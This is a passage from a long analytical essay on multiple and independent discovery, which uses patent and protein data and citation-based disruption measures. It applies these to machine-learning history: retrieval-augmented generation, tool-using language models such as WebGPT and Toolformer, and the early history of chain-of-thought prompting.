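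Interferences are a very narrow test, however. A second count covers 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners later cited about 14% of them as grounds for rejecting a newer application for lack of novelty. Applicants can often overcome such a rejection by narrowing their claims, so Clancy estimates that at most 8% of the patented inventions were actually reinvented over a decade. This estimate is uncertain because some later applicants may have adapted a patent they had read, while others who could have reinvented it found it in a search and stopped.

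For an ordinary scientific paper, the chance that a rival finishes before the news gets out is probably roughly 2–3%. That figure doesn't by itself show how long the result would have taken to appear without its discoverer. It also leaves out Merton's forestalled multiples, for which there is some evidence. A study by Sonja Lück and colleagues, which Clancy describes, found that when the US patent office began to disclose applications after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted the patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15%. This is only the effect of earlier disclosure, so publication could divert more inventors in total.

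### Why famous discoveries have more discoverers

Ogburn and Thomas's list includes only discoveries that were important enough for a history of science and had at least two discoverers. The second condition alone makes the list useless for estimating how often discoveries are made more than once. There is also no obvious list of discoveries made only once to compare it with. The forum post *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* remarks that nobody seems to have compiled a list of discoveries that no one else was close to making.

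The first test matters because important problems attract more people. Merton made having enough people a condition of the hypothesis, writing that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are concentrating on the problem. The number of investigators varies enormously from one problem to the next.

The protein data show this most clearly. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each structure would bring, using only what a biologist could have known before starting, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. Many more groups worked on the proteins with higher estimates. The most popular cluster of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved also received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for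 the rest. This citation gap is weaker evidence than the estimates, because a race might itself attract attention to a protein.

Two other sources support this. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to say that someone had beaten them to a discovery, even after adjusting for how many papers they had written. Christopher Cotropia and David Schwartz found that more valuable patents, measured, for example, by whether their owners kept paying the renewal fees, were more likely to block a later application. Clancy is cautious about the patent evidence because valuable patents also attract more imitators.

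A rough calculation shows how far this can reconcile the lists with the censuses. Suppose a field has 10,000 possible findings. Ten of them obviously matter and attract three groups each on average, while each of the others attracts an average of a twentieth of a group, so most attract none. By the Poisson formula, people will make about 497 of the findings, and about 20 of those, or 4%, will be multiples. But eight of the nine or ten important findings that are made will be multiples. Someone who sampled the whole field would therefore be right to call duplication rare, even though it is normal among the important findings that a historian would list.

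Importance attracts researchers, though, only when they can see it in advance. Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are the ones whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people are looking for them, so if one researcher gives up, there may be no one else to carry on. A historian who knows how things turned out can easily assume, wrongly, that many people must have been looking for such a discovery because it was important.

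### Li, Lin and Wu's case for inevitability

None of the censuses supports a conclusion as strong as that of Li and colleagues, who hold that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Their evidence rests on the disruption index, a score calculated from citations. For any paper, it sorts later papers into three groups. *N*ᵢ of them cite the paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ cite both the paper and its references, and *N*ₖ cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is

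*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the older work, *D* is 0.4. The maximum is 1, when all later papers cite the new paper and none cite the older work. Most papers score close to zero because *N*ₖ is usually very large, and about 70% score zero or below.

Li and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that a paper has displaced its most-cited reference. That reference typically receives about 40% of all citations to the paper's references, so a paper that can't outdo it will rarely score well. They give a biology example, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, which scored 0.88 and displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken proposal that DNA has three strands.

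They then took 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a *D* above 0.2, and grouped those with the same most-cited reference. They call the papers in a group "siblings" and treat them as multiples. The group sizes had a long tail, with far more very large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce. They found the same shape in Merton's 264 multiples, in Simonton's expanded collection of 1,434, and in 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank. This finding is convincing, and it fits the excess of discoveries with six or more discoverers in Merton's data.

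Li and colleagues say the long tail challenges Merton's mathematics but supports the core claim that discoveries are inevitable. But the long tail counts against inevitability, because people miss more discoveries when they spread the same amount of searching more unevenly. Suppose 500 of Price's apples hang low and attract 1.9 hands each on average, while the other 500 attract 0.1. The average is still one hand per apple, but about 527 apples stay on the tree instead of 368.

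The share of breakthroughs that were part of a multiple also matters. Li and colleagues plot 624 multiples, which they identified in their own data with the help of a language model. If these contained two or three papers each, they would account for only about 10–15% of the 12,564 breakthroughs. They would have to average ten papers each to account for half, which seems like a lot even if a few multiples were very large. A rate of 10–15% would be quite high by the standard of the censuses, but it wouldn't justify the claim in their title that breakthroughs are "Multiple, Not Singular".

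Siblings also don't have to be the same discovery. Li and colleagues argue that a displacing paper addresses the same problem as the work it displaces. As evidence, they report that 62% of high-scoring papers share a field label with their most-cited reference, against 1.5% if labels were random. But there are only 292 labels, such as "Molecular Biology", and scientists mostly cite work in their own field anyway. A fairer baseline would be how often ordinary papers share a label with their most-cited reference.

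Inferring that a discovery was inevitable also requires its siblings to be independent, which citations can't establish. Li and colleagues write in one caption that multiple discoveries "are not independent". They say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the double helix, but Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs, and he and Crick knew of her measurements before they finished their model. However close Franklin was to the answer, the two teams' work isn't independent evidence that the discovery was inevitable. Their other example is much better. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in different ways, in 1936 and 1937, that no general procedure can decide every question in logic, and Turing had worked out his proof before learning of Church's.

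The method also doesn't require discoveries to be close in time, as Church's and Turing's were. Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper on chaotic weather displaced one that Lord Rayleigh had published in 1916. If another paper had displaced Rayleigh's in 1925, it would count as Lorenz's sibling despite the 38-year gap. The long gaps on Ogburn and Thomas's list raised the same problem. Li and colleagues don't claim that breakthroughs arrive promptly, since they accept that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when they happen.

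### Simultaneous discoveries that the index misses

The disruption index can also overlook real multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that one citation between two simultaneous papers can sharply lower a score. On 11 November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, now called the J/ψ meson. Their papers appeared in the same issue of a journal and cited each other. Later physicists cited both, so each joint citation looked like a citation to a paper together with one of its references. The two papers scored −0.11 and −0.64, among the least disruptive in the data, but would have scored 0.085 and 0.80 without the mutual citations.

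So the index can exclude a well-documented double discovery and include two papers written decades apart. Li and colleagues' data will tend to leave out pairs in which one team acknowledged the other, and these are often the cases where we know most about who did what and when.

Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this by looking at each paper's place in the whole citation network. They generated many random paths through the network, stepping from each paper to one it cites, and trained a model to predict which papers appear near each other on these paths. The model gives each paper two positions in an abstract space, a "past" position reflecting the work it draws on and a "future" position reflecting the work that draws on it. The farther apart the two positions are, the more disruptive the paper. If two papers report the same discovery, later researchers should use them in much the same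 way, so their future positions should be close together.

Among 332,518 papers in American Physical Society journals, Kim and colleagues picked out the 18,417 pairs from the same year whose future positions were closest to each other. There were too many to check by hand, so after removing review articles they examined the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. They judged 64 of these to be simultaneous discoveries. For 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. The other 34 were independent, and their authors had acknowledged the other team's work in the text or references.

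Those 34 are 42% of the highly cited physics papers that the method had already flagged, not of all highly cited physics papers. If the same share held for all the flagged papers, independent multiples would make up just under 5% of the physics papers in the collection. That estimate may be too high, because less important work probably has fewer rivals, or too low, because the search missed pairs published on either side of New Year or in different journals. Still, it is of the same order as the 2.9% for proteins, which is reassuring because the methods are so different.

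### Applying the rates to machine learning

None of these counts covers machine learning. Kim and colleagues looked for pairs only in physics, and Li and colleagues left out conference papers, which include much of the most important work in machine learning. The index also seems badly suited to the field. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was among the ten breakthroughs that scientists nominated most often in a survey Li and colleagues used. It scored 0.03 on the index, far below their cut-off of 0.2.

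The machine learning cases that people cite, such as the variational autoencoder and flow matching, therefore form a list like Ogburn and Thomas's. People remember them because the techniques became important and had two or three discoverers. To get a rate, someone would have to draw papers at random from a conference and, for each one, look for another paper that independently made the same discovery. Authors' notes on concurrent work would help, as similar acknowledgements did in physics.

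The result of such a count is hard to guess. Duplication should be more common in machine learning than in structural biology, because many researchers work on the same benchmarks and some experiments are cheap. But preprints also spread results quickly, which may prevent more duplicates than in a slower field, where a rival three months behind might finish without knowing about the first result. A low rate of duplication in machine learning therefore wouldn't show that few people were close to a given technique.

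## Retrieval, browsing and tool use in language models

Between June 2019 and July 2020, researchers at Google, Facebook and several universities released six systems, including REALM and RAG, that look up information while they answer questions or predict text. Four of the six came out within five months. The papers cite one another, reuse one another's parts and share several authors, so their close timing does not by itself show independent discovery.

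### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model without retrieval answers from what it learned in training. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, pointed out that developers can't easily update such a model's knowledge and that users can't easily see where an answer came from. Their system, RAG, retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses them when writing its answer.

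1. Before anyone asks a question, the developers cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
2. When a question *x* arrives, another encoder turns it into a vector of the same length.
3. The system scores a passage *z* by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Fast search software finds the few passages with the highest scores without checking all 21 million.
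4. The system converts those scores into probabilities, *p*(*z*|*x*), by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
5. A text-writing model, the generator, reads the question together with each passage and gives every possible answer *y* a probability, *p*(*y*|*x*, *z*).
6. The system averages these probabilities, giving more weight to passages with higher scores.

The last step is the formula

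*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σ *p*(*z*|*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*, *z*)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages.

RAG took its retriever from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" One useful passage describes Sala Baker as best known for playing the villain Sauron. A keyword search would have trouble finding this passage because it doesn't contain the words "bad guy", but the retriever's encoders can learn to place "bad guy" near "villain".

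Suppose the system retrieves that passage and two less helpful ones, with these invented numbers:

| Passage | Weight from the retriever | Probability of "Sauron" given the passage | Product | Push on the passage's score in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sala Baker's role | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| Where the films were shot | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.15 |
| Tolkien's career | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | −0.10 |

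The products add up to 0.60, the probability of answering "Sauron". Even with an unhelpful passage, the generator has a 0.3 chance of answering correctly, because it learned something about the story in training.

The last column explains how the retriever can learn without anyone labelling the useful passages. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, had already published the same formula, and they worked out that training on a correct answer pushes each passage's score by

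*r*(*z*) = [*p*(*y*|*x*, *z*) / *p*(*y*|*x*) − 1] *p*(*z*|*x*)

For the Sala Baker passage, this is (0.9/0.6 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.25. A passage's score rises if it makes the right answer more likely than average and falls if it makes that answer less likely.

In a real example, Guu and colleagues hid the word "Fermat" in a sentence about why an equilateral triangle is easy to construct. BERT, without retrieval, gave it a probability of about 1 in 90 trillion. REALM gave it a probability close to 1 when using a retrieved passage about the Fermat prime 257, and 0.129 after averaging over all eight retrieved documents. The retriever therefore can't have put more than about 13% of its weight on that passage, but the averaged probability was still an enormous improvement over BERT's.

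RAG comes in two versions. In one, a single passage has to support the whole answer. The other can use a different passage for each token, so it can combine passages within an answer. When this second version wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it drew mainly on one passage for *The Sun Also Rises* and on another for *A Farewell to Arms*.

Lewis and colleagues could also update the system by giving it a different copy of Wikipedia. They asked it about 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. It named about 70% of the leaders correctly with the copy from the right year, and 12% or less with the copy from the wrong year.

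### From DrQA to Fusion-in-Decoder

In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) described DrQA, an earlier system that picked five Wikipedia articles by matching keywords and then used a trained network to find the answer in them. One version answered 49.4% of the test questions correctly when given the right article, but only 27.1% when it had to search Wikipedia itself. They ended by naming two "obvious angles of attack", one of which was to train the search and the reading together.

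Even so, *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) did not appear until 26 months later. It presented ORQA, which it described as the first system to learn both the retriever and the reader from only questions and answers. An untrained retriever choosing among 13 million passages almost never finds a useful one, so it gets no training signal about which passage it should have chosen. It can also be rewarded for a passage that contains the answer by coincidence. If the question is how many districts Alabama has and the answer is seven, a passage calling Alabama one of seven states with a certain food tax would count as a correct match.

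Lee and colleagues got round this by first training the retriever on the inverse cloze task. They took a sentence out of a passage and trained the retriever to pick the passage it came from. For example, given a sentence about zebras' stamina helping them outrun predators, the retriever had to find the surrounding text about how zebras gallop and zigzag. The researchers left the sentence in its passage 10% of the time so that the retriever would also learn to match exact words.

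ORQA built all its parts from BERT, which came out in October 2018, so the gap looks more like eight months if people had been waiting for BERT. But Lee and colleagues still had to think of the pretraining task, and we can't tell from the record how long others would have taken to do so. Chen and colleagues had called the goal obvious in 2017, but that doesn't show that the way to reach it was obvious too.

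In November 2019 Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, took a different route with kNN-LM. They ran a finished language model over a large body of text and stored a vector for the words leading up to each point, along with the word that came next. When the model has to predict a word, it looks up the 1,024 most similar stored contexts and mixes their next words with its own guess:

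*p*(*y*|*x*) = *λ* *p*ₖNN(*y*|*x*) + (1 − *λ*) *p*LM(*y*|*x*)

On one standard benchmark, the best *λ* was 0.25, so three quarters of the prediction still came from the model. Without further training, the method reduced perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, from 18.65 to 16.12, or to 15.79 with an extra memory for recent words. A model trained on 100 million word fragments that retrieved from a store of 3 billion did better than a model trained on all 3 billion.

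In February 2020, REALM moved retrieval into pretraining. Guu and colleagues hid names and dates in ordinary text and trained the retriever to find documents that helped fill the gaps. As the passage encoder learned, the stored vectors went out of date, so a second program recalculated all of them about every 500 training steps. When Guu and colleagues recalculated them 30 times less often, the score on their development questions fell from 38.2 to 28.7. They copied ORQA's settings for the final stage of training, so they could attribute the improvement over ORQA to the new pretraining.

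Two months later, Karpukhin and colleagues at Facebook got a slightly better result with a much simpler method. Their Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) learned from pairs of questions and passages. For each question, its encoders had to score the right passage above the passages for the other questions in the batch and one misleading passage from a keyword search. Trained on only 1,000 pairs, DPR beat keyword search at finding passages that contained the answer. When the team trained the retriever and reader together, as ORQA had done, the score fell from 41.5 to 39.8.

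RAG followed in May. It combined DPR's retriever with BART, a model that writes text, so it could compose an answer instead of copying one from a passage. It answered 11.8% of questions correctly even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. In July, *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder. Its generator processes each passage separately and combines the results only as it writes. Computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of passages, not its square, which made it possible to use 100 passages at once.

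Most of these systems can be compared on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with short answers. The score is the percentage of a system's answers that exactly match an accepted one.

| System | Released | Gap from the row above | What it retrieved | What it trained | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQA | April 2017 | – | 5 articles, by keyword | The reader | None (29.8 on SQuAD questions) |
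| ORQA | June 2019 | 26 months | 5 passages | Question encoder and reader together, after a warm-up for both encoders | 33.3 |
| kNN-LM | November 2019 | 5 months | 1,024 stored contexts | Nothing new | None (perplexity 15.79) |
| REALM | February 2020 | 3 months | 5 passages | Both encoders and the reader in pretraining, then all but the passage encoder | 40.4 |
| DPR | April 2020 | 2 months | Up to 100 passages | Both encoders, and separately a reader | 41.5 |
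| RAG | May 2020 | 6 weeks | 5 or 10 passages in training | Question encoder and generator | 44.5 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | July 2020 | 6 weeks | 100 passages | The generator | 51.4 |

The scores rose quickly because of larger models and more retrieved passages, as well as better ideas about retrieval. Fusion-in-Decoder's best version had 770 million parameters, against REALM's 330 million, and it processed 20 times as many passages. Increasing the number of passages from 10 to 100 raised the score by about 3.5 points.

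### How independent were REALM, DPR and RAG?

Lewis and colleagues call REALM and ORQA "two recently introduced models" with promising results, and say that both had only been tried on questions where the answer can be copied from a passage. They also explain that, unlike in REALM, they did not recalculate the stored passage vectors or use special pretraining. This account is based on the revised text, and the first version may be worded differently.

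Later interviews give a little evidence about what happened before publication. Patrick Lewis told Merritt (2023), in *What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation, aka RAG?*, that his team had been looking for ways to pack more knowledge into a model's parameters. According to Merritt, a paper by Google researchers inspired the team to put a searchable index in the middle of a trained system. Lewis then plugged in a retriever from another team at the company, and the first results were unexpectedly good. Merritt doesn't name the Google paper. If it was REALM, RAG can't have been independent of REALM. If it was ORQA, work on RAG may have begun before REALM appeared, but RAG and REALM both started from ORQA.

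Douwe Kiela, another RAG author, gives an earlier motive. Wolfberg reports in *From RAG to Richness* that Kiela's team realised soon after 2018 that language models would have trouble with out-of-date knowledge. This is plausible, and would mean the team had its own reasons for wanting retrieval. But the article promotes Kiela's company on the blog of Nvidia, one of the company's investors, and partly credits the RAG paper to Kiela's business partner, who didn't co-write it. It's weak evidence about who thought of what, and wanting retrieval doesn't mean the team already had a method for it.

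The teams had a lot in common:

- **BERT.** ORQA, REALM and DPR all built their encoders from it, and RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder inherited it with DPR's retriever.
- **Data.** Lee and colleagues made the version of Natural Questions that the later systems used. They also chose a copy of Wikipedia from 20 December 2018, because DrQA's was no longer publicly available, and the later teams used a copy from the same month.
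- **ORQA.** REALM used its warm-up exercise and DPR set out to do better without it.
- **People.** Kenton Lee and Ming-Wei Chang worked on both ORQA and REALM. Patrick Lewis, Vladimir Karpukhin and Wen-tau Yih worked on both DPR and RAG, and Danqi Chen on both DrQA and DPR. Mike Lewis worked on both kNN-LM and RAG.

RAG's closest relative may be SpanSeqGen rather than REALM. Sewon Min and colleagues released SpanSeqGen in April 2020, about a month before RAG came out, and Izacard and Grave name it and RAG as the two earlier systems most similar to their own. Like RAG, SpanSeqGen generated answers from retrieved passages, the step that distinguishes RAG from REALM. It scored 42.5 on Natural Questions, only two points below RAG. The two systems are alike in mechanism and purpose, but they can't count as the work of two separate groups, because Min was also an author of DPR, and Lewis and colleagues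 thank her for "productive discussions".

REALM and DPR are the better case of independent discovery. Karpukhin and colleagues, who developed DPR, describe REALM as concurrent work, and DPR borrows nothing obvious from it. Both teams wanted a learned retriever that would beat keyword search at finding answers, but REALM learns by filling gaps in ordinary text, while DPR needs question-passage pairs. Both teams also had a recent and very specific hint from ORQA. The pair is therefore decent evidence only that more than one team could improve on ORQA within a year of its appearance.

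The six-week gap between the RAG paper and Fusion-in-Decoder doesn't show that Izacard and Grave had the idea before RAG appeared, though they may well have. They started from an existing retriever and generator, and they report that one version took 425 processor-hours to train, which is less than seven hours on the 64 processors they used. Six weeks could therefore have been enough time to read the RAG paper and respond to it. It would have been too short for REALM, which required an enormous pretraining run.

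### Browsing with a search engine

All these systems searched a fixed collection of text. In July 2021, researchers at Facebook extended retrieval to the live internet in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*. The paper describes its work as a richer version of earlier work on conversation, and RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder as improvements on older retrieval methods. The model learned from examples in which people playing the knowledgeable partner in a conversation ran searches as they chatted.

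Five months later, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) went further by giving GPT-3 a text-only browser to move around web pages. At each step, the model receives a written summary that includes the question and the part of the page it is viewing. It replies with a command, such as searching Bing, clicking a link, scrolling, finding a phrase or quoting a passage. The browser carries out the command and returns a new summary, which is the model's only memory of its earlier steps. When the model has collected enough quotations or run out of steps, it receives the question and the quotations and writes an answer with references.

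GPT-3 couldn't use the browsing commands without training, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people browsing and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Most of the demonstrations answered questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose the better of two answers, and trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer.

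Nakano and colleagues tried two ways of using the reward model. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to train the browsing model to get higher scores, and people preferred its answers to those of a model trained only by imitation 58% of the time. In the second, the browsing model answered the same question 64 times and submitted the highest-scoring answer, which people preferred to the imitation-only model's answer 68% of the time. They suggest that many attempts help because the web is unpredictable, and the model can visit more sites and then evaluate what it found.

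The best version, which used imitation and then picked from 64 answers, beat the human demonstrators' answers in 56% of comparisons. Imitation alone wouldn't normally get above 50%, so people's preferences must have helped. This version also beat the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, but Nakano and colleagues considered this test less meaningful, partly because Reddit answers have a different style.

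The WebGPT paper cites REALM and RAG as work on finding better documents, and explains that OpenAI used an existing search engine, Bing, so that the team could concentrate on teaching the model to use it. So although WebGPT came after RAG and deals with the same problem, it doesn't contain RAG's trained retriever. If nobody had built RAG, OpenAI would still have had GPT-3, Bing and people to demonstrate browsing.

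In January 2022, five weeks after WebGPT, Google published a paper on LaMDA, a conversational model that had learned from human-written examples to consult a search system, a calculator and a translator. In March, DeepMind published GopherCite, which read Google search results and supported its answers with word-for-word quotations. DeepMind also trained it on people's preferences between answers.

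### Calling calculators and running programs

Language models of the time were bad at arithmetic, which a calculator does perfectly. In May 2022, two groups published systems that used tools beyond search engines to address such weaknesses. AI21 Labs' MRKL sent each request to whichever specialised module suited it, such as a calculator or a database. Google's TALM was a single model that wrote out its tool calls as text. It started from a small number of examples, made its own attempts, and trained on those that led to correct answers.

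Three systems released that autumn needed no new training. In October, researchers from Princeton and Google released ReAct, which prompts a model to alternate between reasoning in words and taking actions such as searching Wikipedia. On 18 November a group mainly from Carnegie Mellon posted PAL (program-aided language models), and on 22 November Wenhu Chen and colleagues posted Program of Thoughts. In both, the prompt contains a few problems solved as short computer programs. The model writes a program for the new problem, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs it. To find how many eggs remain from three boxes of twelve after someone eats five, the model only has to write "3 * 12 − 5", and the interpreter calculates 31.

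Toolformer, from February 2023, learns to use tools with almost no human examples. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier systems either needed a lot of human annotation, as LaMDA and internet-augmented dialogue did, or worked only on particular tasks, as they thought TALM and PAL did. They wanted a model that would decide for itself when a tool was worth using.

Toolformer gave the language model GPT-J a prompt containing a few examples of a tool in use and had it insert possible calls to the tool into a large collection of ordinary text. One example is a sentence in which 400 out of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. Just before "29%", the model might insert a request to the calculator for 400/1400, which a program then carries out to get 0.29.

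The next step is to throw away the calls that don't help. Let *L*⁺ be the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the words that follow, when it can see both the call and the result. Let *L*⁻ be its loss without that help, taken as the lower of two values, one with no call at all and the other with a call but no result. Schick and colleagues keep the call only if

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold. Suppose the model gives "29%" a probability of 0.05 without the result and 0.5 with it. Counting only that word, the loss falls from −log 0.05, about 3.0, to −log 0.5, about 0.7. The difference is 2.3, so the call would survive a threshold of 1. (The real calculation averages over several following words and gives the nearest ones the most weight.)

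Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-J on the text containing the calls that passed the filter. When the model writes a call, the program pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result and resumes. The filter was very selective for some tools. At a threshold of 1, only 994 examples with calculator calls passed, compared with about 61,000 for Wikipedia search.

Toolformer beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5 to 19 points on three tests that involve completing a statement with a missing fact. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. It did so by sending nearly every question to Atlas, another model that answers questions by retrieval. Atlas's lead author, Gautier Izacard, had earlier written the Fusion-in-Decoder paper, so Toolformer's success on these tests depended on the earlier retrieval work in a way that WebGPT's did not.

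WebGPT and Toolformer can both search for information, but they were trained very differently. WebGPT needed thousands of human demonstrations and judgments. Toolformer learned from ordinary text, counting a tool call as useful if it made the next words easier to predict. This training signal is much cheaper to collect, but it rewards only calls that help predict the text immediately after them. Toolformer could make only one call per input in these tests, whereas WebGPT could take up to 100 browsing steps.

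| System | Released | Gap from the row above | What it could use | How it learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-augmented dialogue | July 2021 | 12 months after Fusion-in-Decoder | Search engine | Conversations in which people searched |
| WebGPT | December 2021 | 5 months | Text-only web browser | Human demonstrations and preferences |
| LaMDA | January 2022 | 5 weeks | Search, calculator, translator | Human-written examples |
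| GopherCite | March 2022 | 2 months | Search results | Human preferences |
| MRKL | May 2022 | 6 weeks | Calculator, databases and other modules | Separate training to choose a module and pass it the right input |
| TALM | May 2022 | 3 weeks | Search, calculator | A few examples, then its own successes |
| ReAct | October 2022 | 4 months | Wikipedia search and other actions | Prompting |
| PAL | November 2022 | 6 weeks | Python | Prompting |
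| Program of Thoughts | November 2022 | 4 days | Python | Prompting |
| Toolformer | February 2023 | 11 weeks | Search, question answering, calculator, translator, calendar | Its own calls, filtered by usefulness |

### Which of the tool-use pairs were real multiples?

"Tool use" is about as broad a label as the "steamboat" that Schmookler complained about. Many of the ten systems that appeared in 19 months would fail the check for a common mechanism, so the count overstates the duplication. MRKL and TALM, for instance, came out in the same month and could both do arithmetic with a calculator, but MRKL was a collection of modules with a router between them, while TALM was one model trained on its own successful calls. A developer who knew only one of them would have had to invent much of the other.

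PAL and Program of Thoughts are the clearest multiple in either table. An expert would recognise them as the same procedure, and both groups wanted it mainly to stop models making mistakes in calculation. The papers appeared four days apart, which is too short a time for either group to have run its experiments in response to the other's paper. But both groups started from chain-of-thought prompting, which had become well known earlier in 2022, and replaced its written steps with code. Both also relied on Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write programs. So the pair suggests only that the last step was easy for anyone who had a good code-writing model and had read about chain-of-thought prompting.

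WebGPT and LaMDA are less alike but probably more independent. Each needed a large collection of examples from human workers, which nobody could have planned, paid for and used in the five weeks between the papers. OpenAI and Google must therefore have decided separately to teach a model to look things up from human demonstrations. LaMDA sent queries to a set of tools, while WebGPT followed links and scrolled through pages. They count as a multiple discovery if the discovery is that people can teach a language model to consult a search engine, but not if it is that a language model can browse the web.

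GopherCite is closer to WebGPT in purpose, because both give readers quotations for checking an answer. But GopherCite didn't browse, and its developers had three months in which to read the WebGPT paper. They may have finished most of their work before it appeared, but a project's internal records would be much better evidence of that than publication dates.

TALM and Toolformer also share the important idea that a model can produce its own tool calls and learn from the ones that worked. TALM kept calls that led to a correct final answer, while Toolformer kept calls that made the following text easier to predict. Toolformer appeared nine months after TALM and cites it, so Toolformer is a successor, although an original one.

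### Retrieval and tool use since then

Retrieval has become a routine part of language-model products. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) cites uses as specialised as kidney medicine, and work comparing retrieval with giving a model a very long text to read. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) returns to REALM's question of how much a model should store in its parameters and how much it should look up. Retrieval has also become harder to distinguish from tool use. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026) cites "agentic" versions, in which a model can plan its own searches and decide whether it needs more, much as WebGPT did with Bing in 2021.

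## Chain-of-thought prompting

In July 2020, players of an online adventure game were getting a language model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answered. About 18 months later, a group at Google named the method chain-of-thought prompting and showed how much it improved scores on standard tests. AI safety researchers have since debated whether AI would have advanced much faster if the players' method had spread sooner.

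### Why writing out the steps helps

Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 36. Someone with a pencil could do it in five steps:

1. 40 × 30 = 1,200
2. 7 × 30 = 210
3. 40 × 6 = 240
4. 7 × 6 = 42
5. 1,200 + 210 + 240 + 42 = 1,692

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, it reported that the model got only 29% of two-digit multiplications right. GPT-3 had to give each answer without first writing down any partial results. A model of this kind does a fixed amount of computation for each word fragment it writes, and a long calculation may need more than that. If the model writes down a partial result, it can use it in later steps. In *NN Inner Monologue*, the writer Gwern Branwen describes the model's own output as a substitute for the working memory it lacks. He suspects that models don't write out steps by default because people rarely do so in the text that models learn to imitate.

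Branwen also gives a simple model of the errors. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a mistake in any step spoils the answer, then all *n* steps succeed with probability

*p*ⁿ

If the chance of getting each step right, *p*, is 90%, the chance of getting five steps right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 99% per step, it is about 95%. Writing the steps out turns one hard problem into several easy ones, which can raise *p*, and a small rise in *p* makes a correct final answer much more likely. The difference grows with the number of steps. Over 20 steps, the chance of success is 82% at 99% per step, but only 12% at 90%.

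The same formula suggests why small models gain so little. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a five-step problem only about 3% of the time. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested some rival explanations in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They gave LaMDA, a model with 137 billion parameters, word problems for schoolchildren from a collection called GSM8K. It solved 6.5% of the problems when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. It solved 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots instead, which was meant to give it the same extra computation without any content, and 6.1% when it gave the answer before the reasoning. So for this model the steps had to contain something useful and come before the answer.

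The effect also has some theoretical support. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer that can write enough intermediate steps can solve problems that no transformer can solve by answering immediately.

A researcher with ties to the Santa Fe Institute, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), accepts that chains of thought improve accuracy but says that they don't necessarily match what goes on inside the model. She adds that much of the text is useless and can be removed.

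### Models trained on written solutions

The idea of having a model show its work is older than GPT-3. In May 2017, Wang Ling and colleagues at DeepMind and Oxford published *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*. They collected about 100,000 algebra questions, each with five possible answers and a solution in ordinary English, and trained networks to write the solution before choosing an answer.

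A standard network trained in this way scored 20.8%, about the same as guessing. Ling and colleagues got 36.4% from a network that also carried out hidden operations, such as multiplying two numbers, as it wrote. Written steps alone therefore did little to help the small networks of 2017, which fits the error calculation.

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI made a much clearer comparison in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (October 2021). The paper introduced GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems with written solutions. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved 20.6% of the test problems when fine-tuned on the full solutions, and 5.2% when fine-tuned on the final answers alone.

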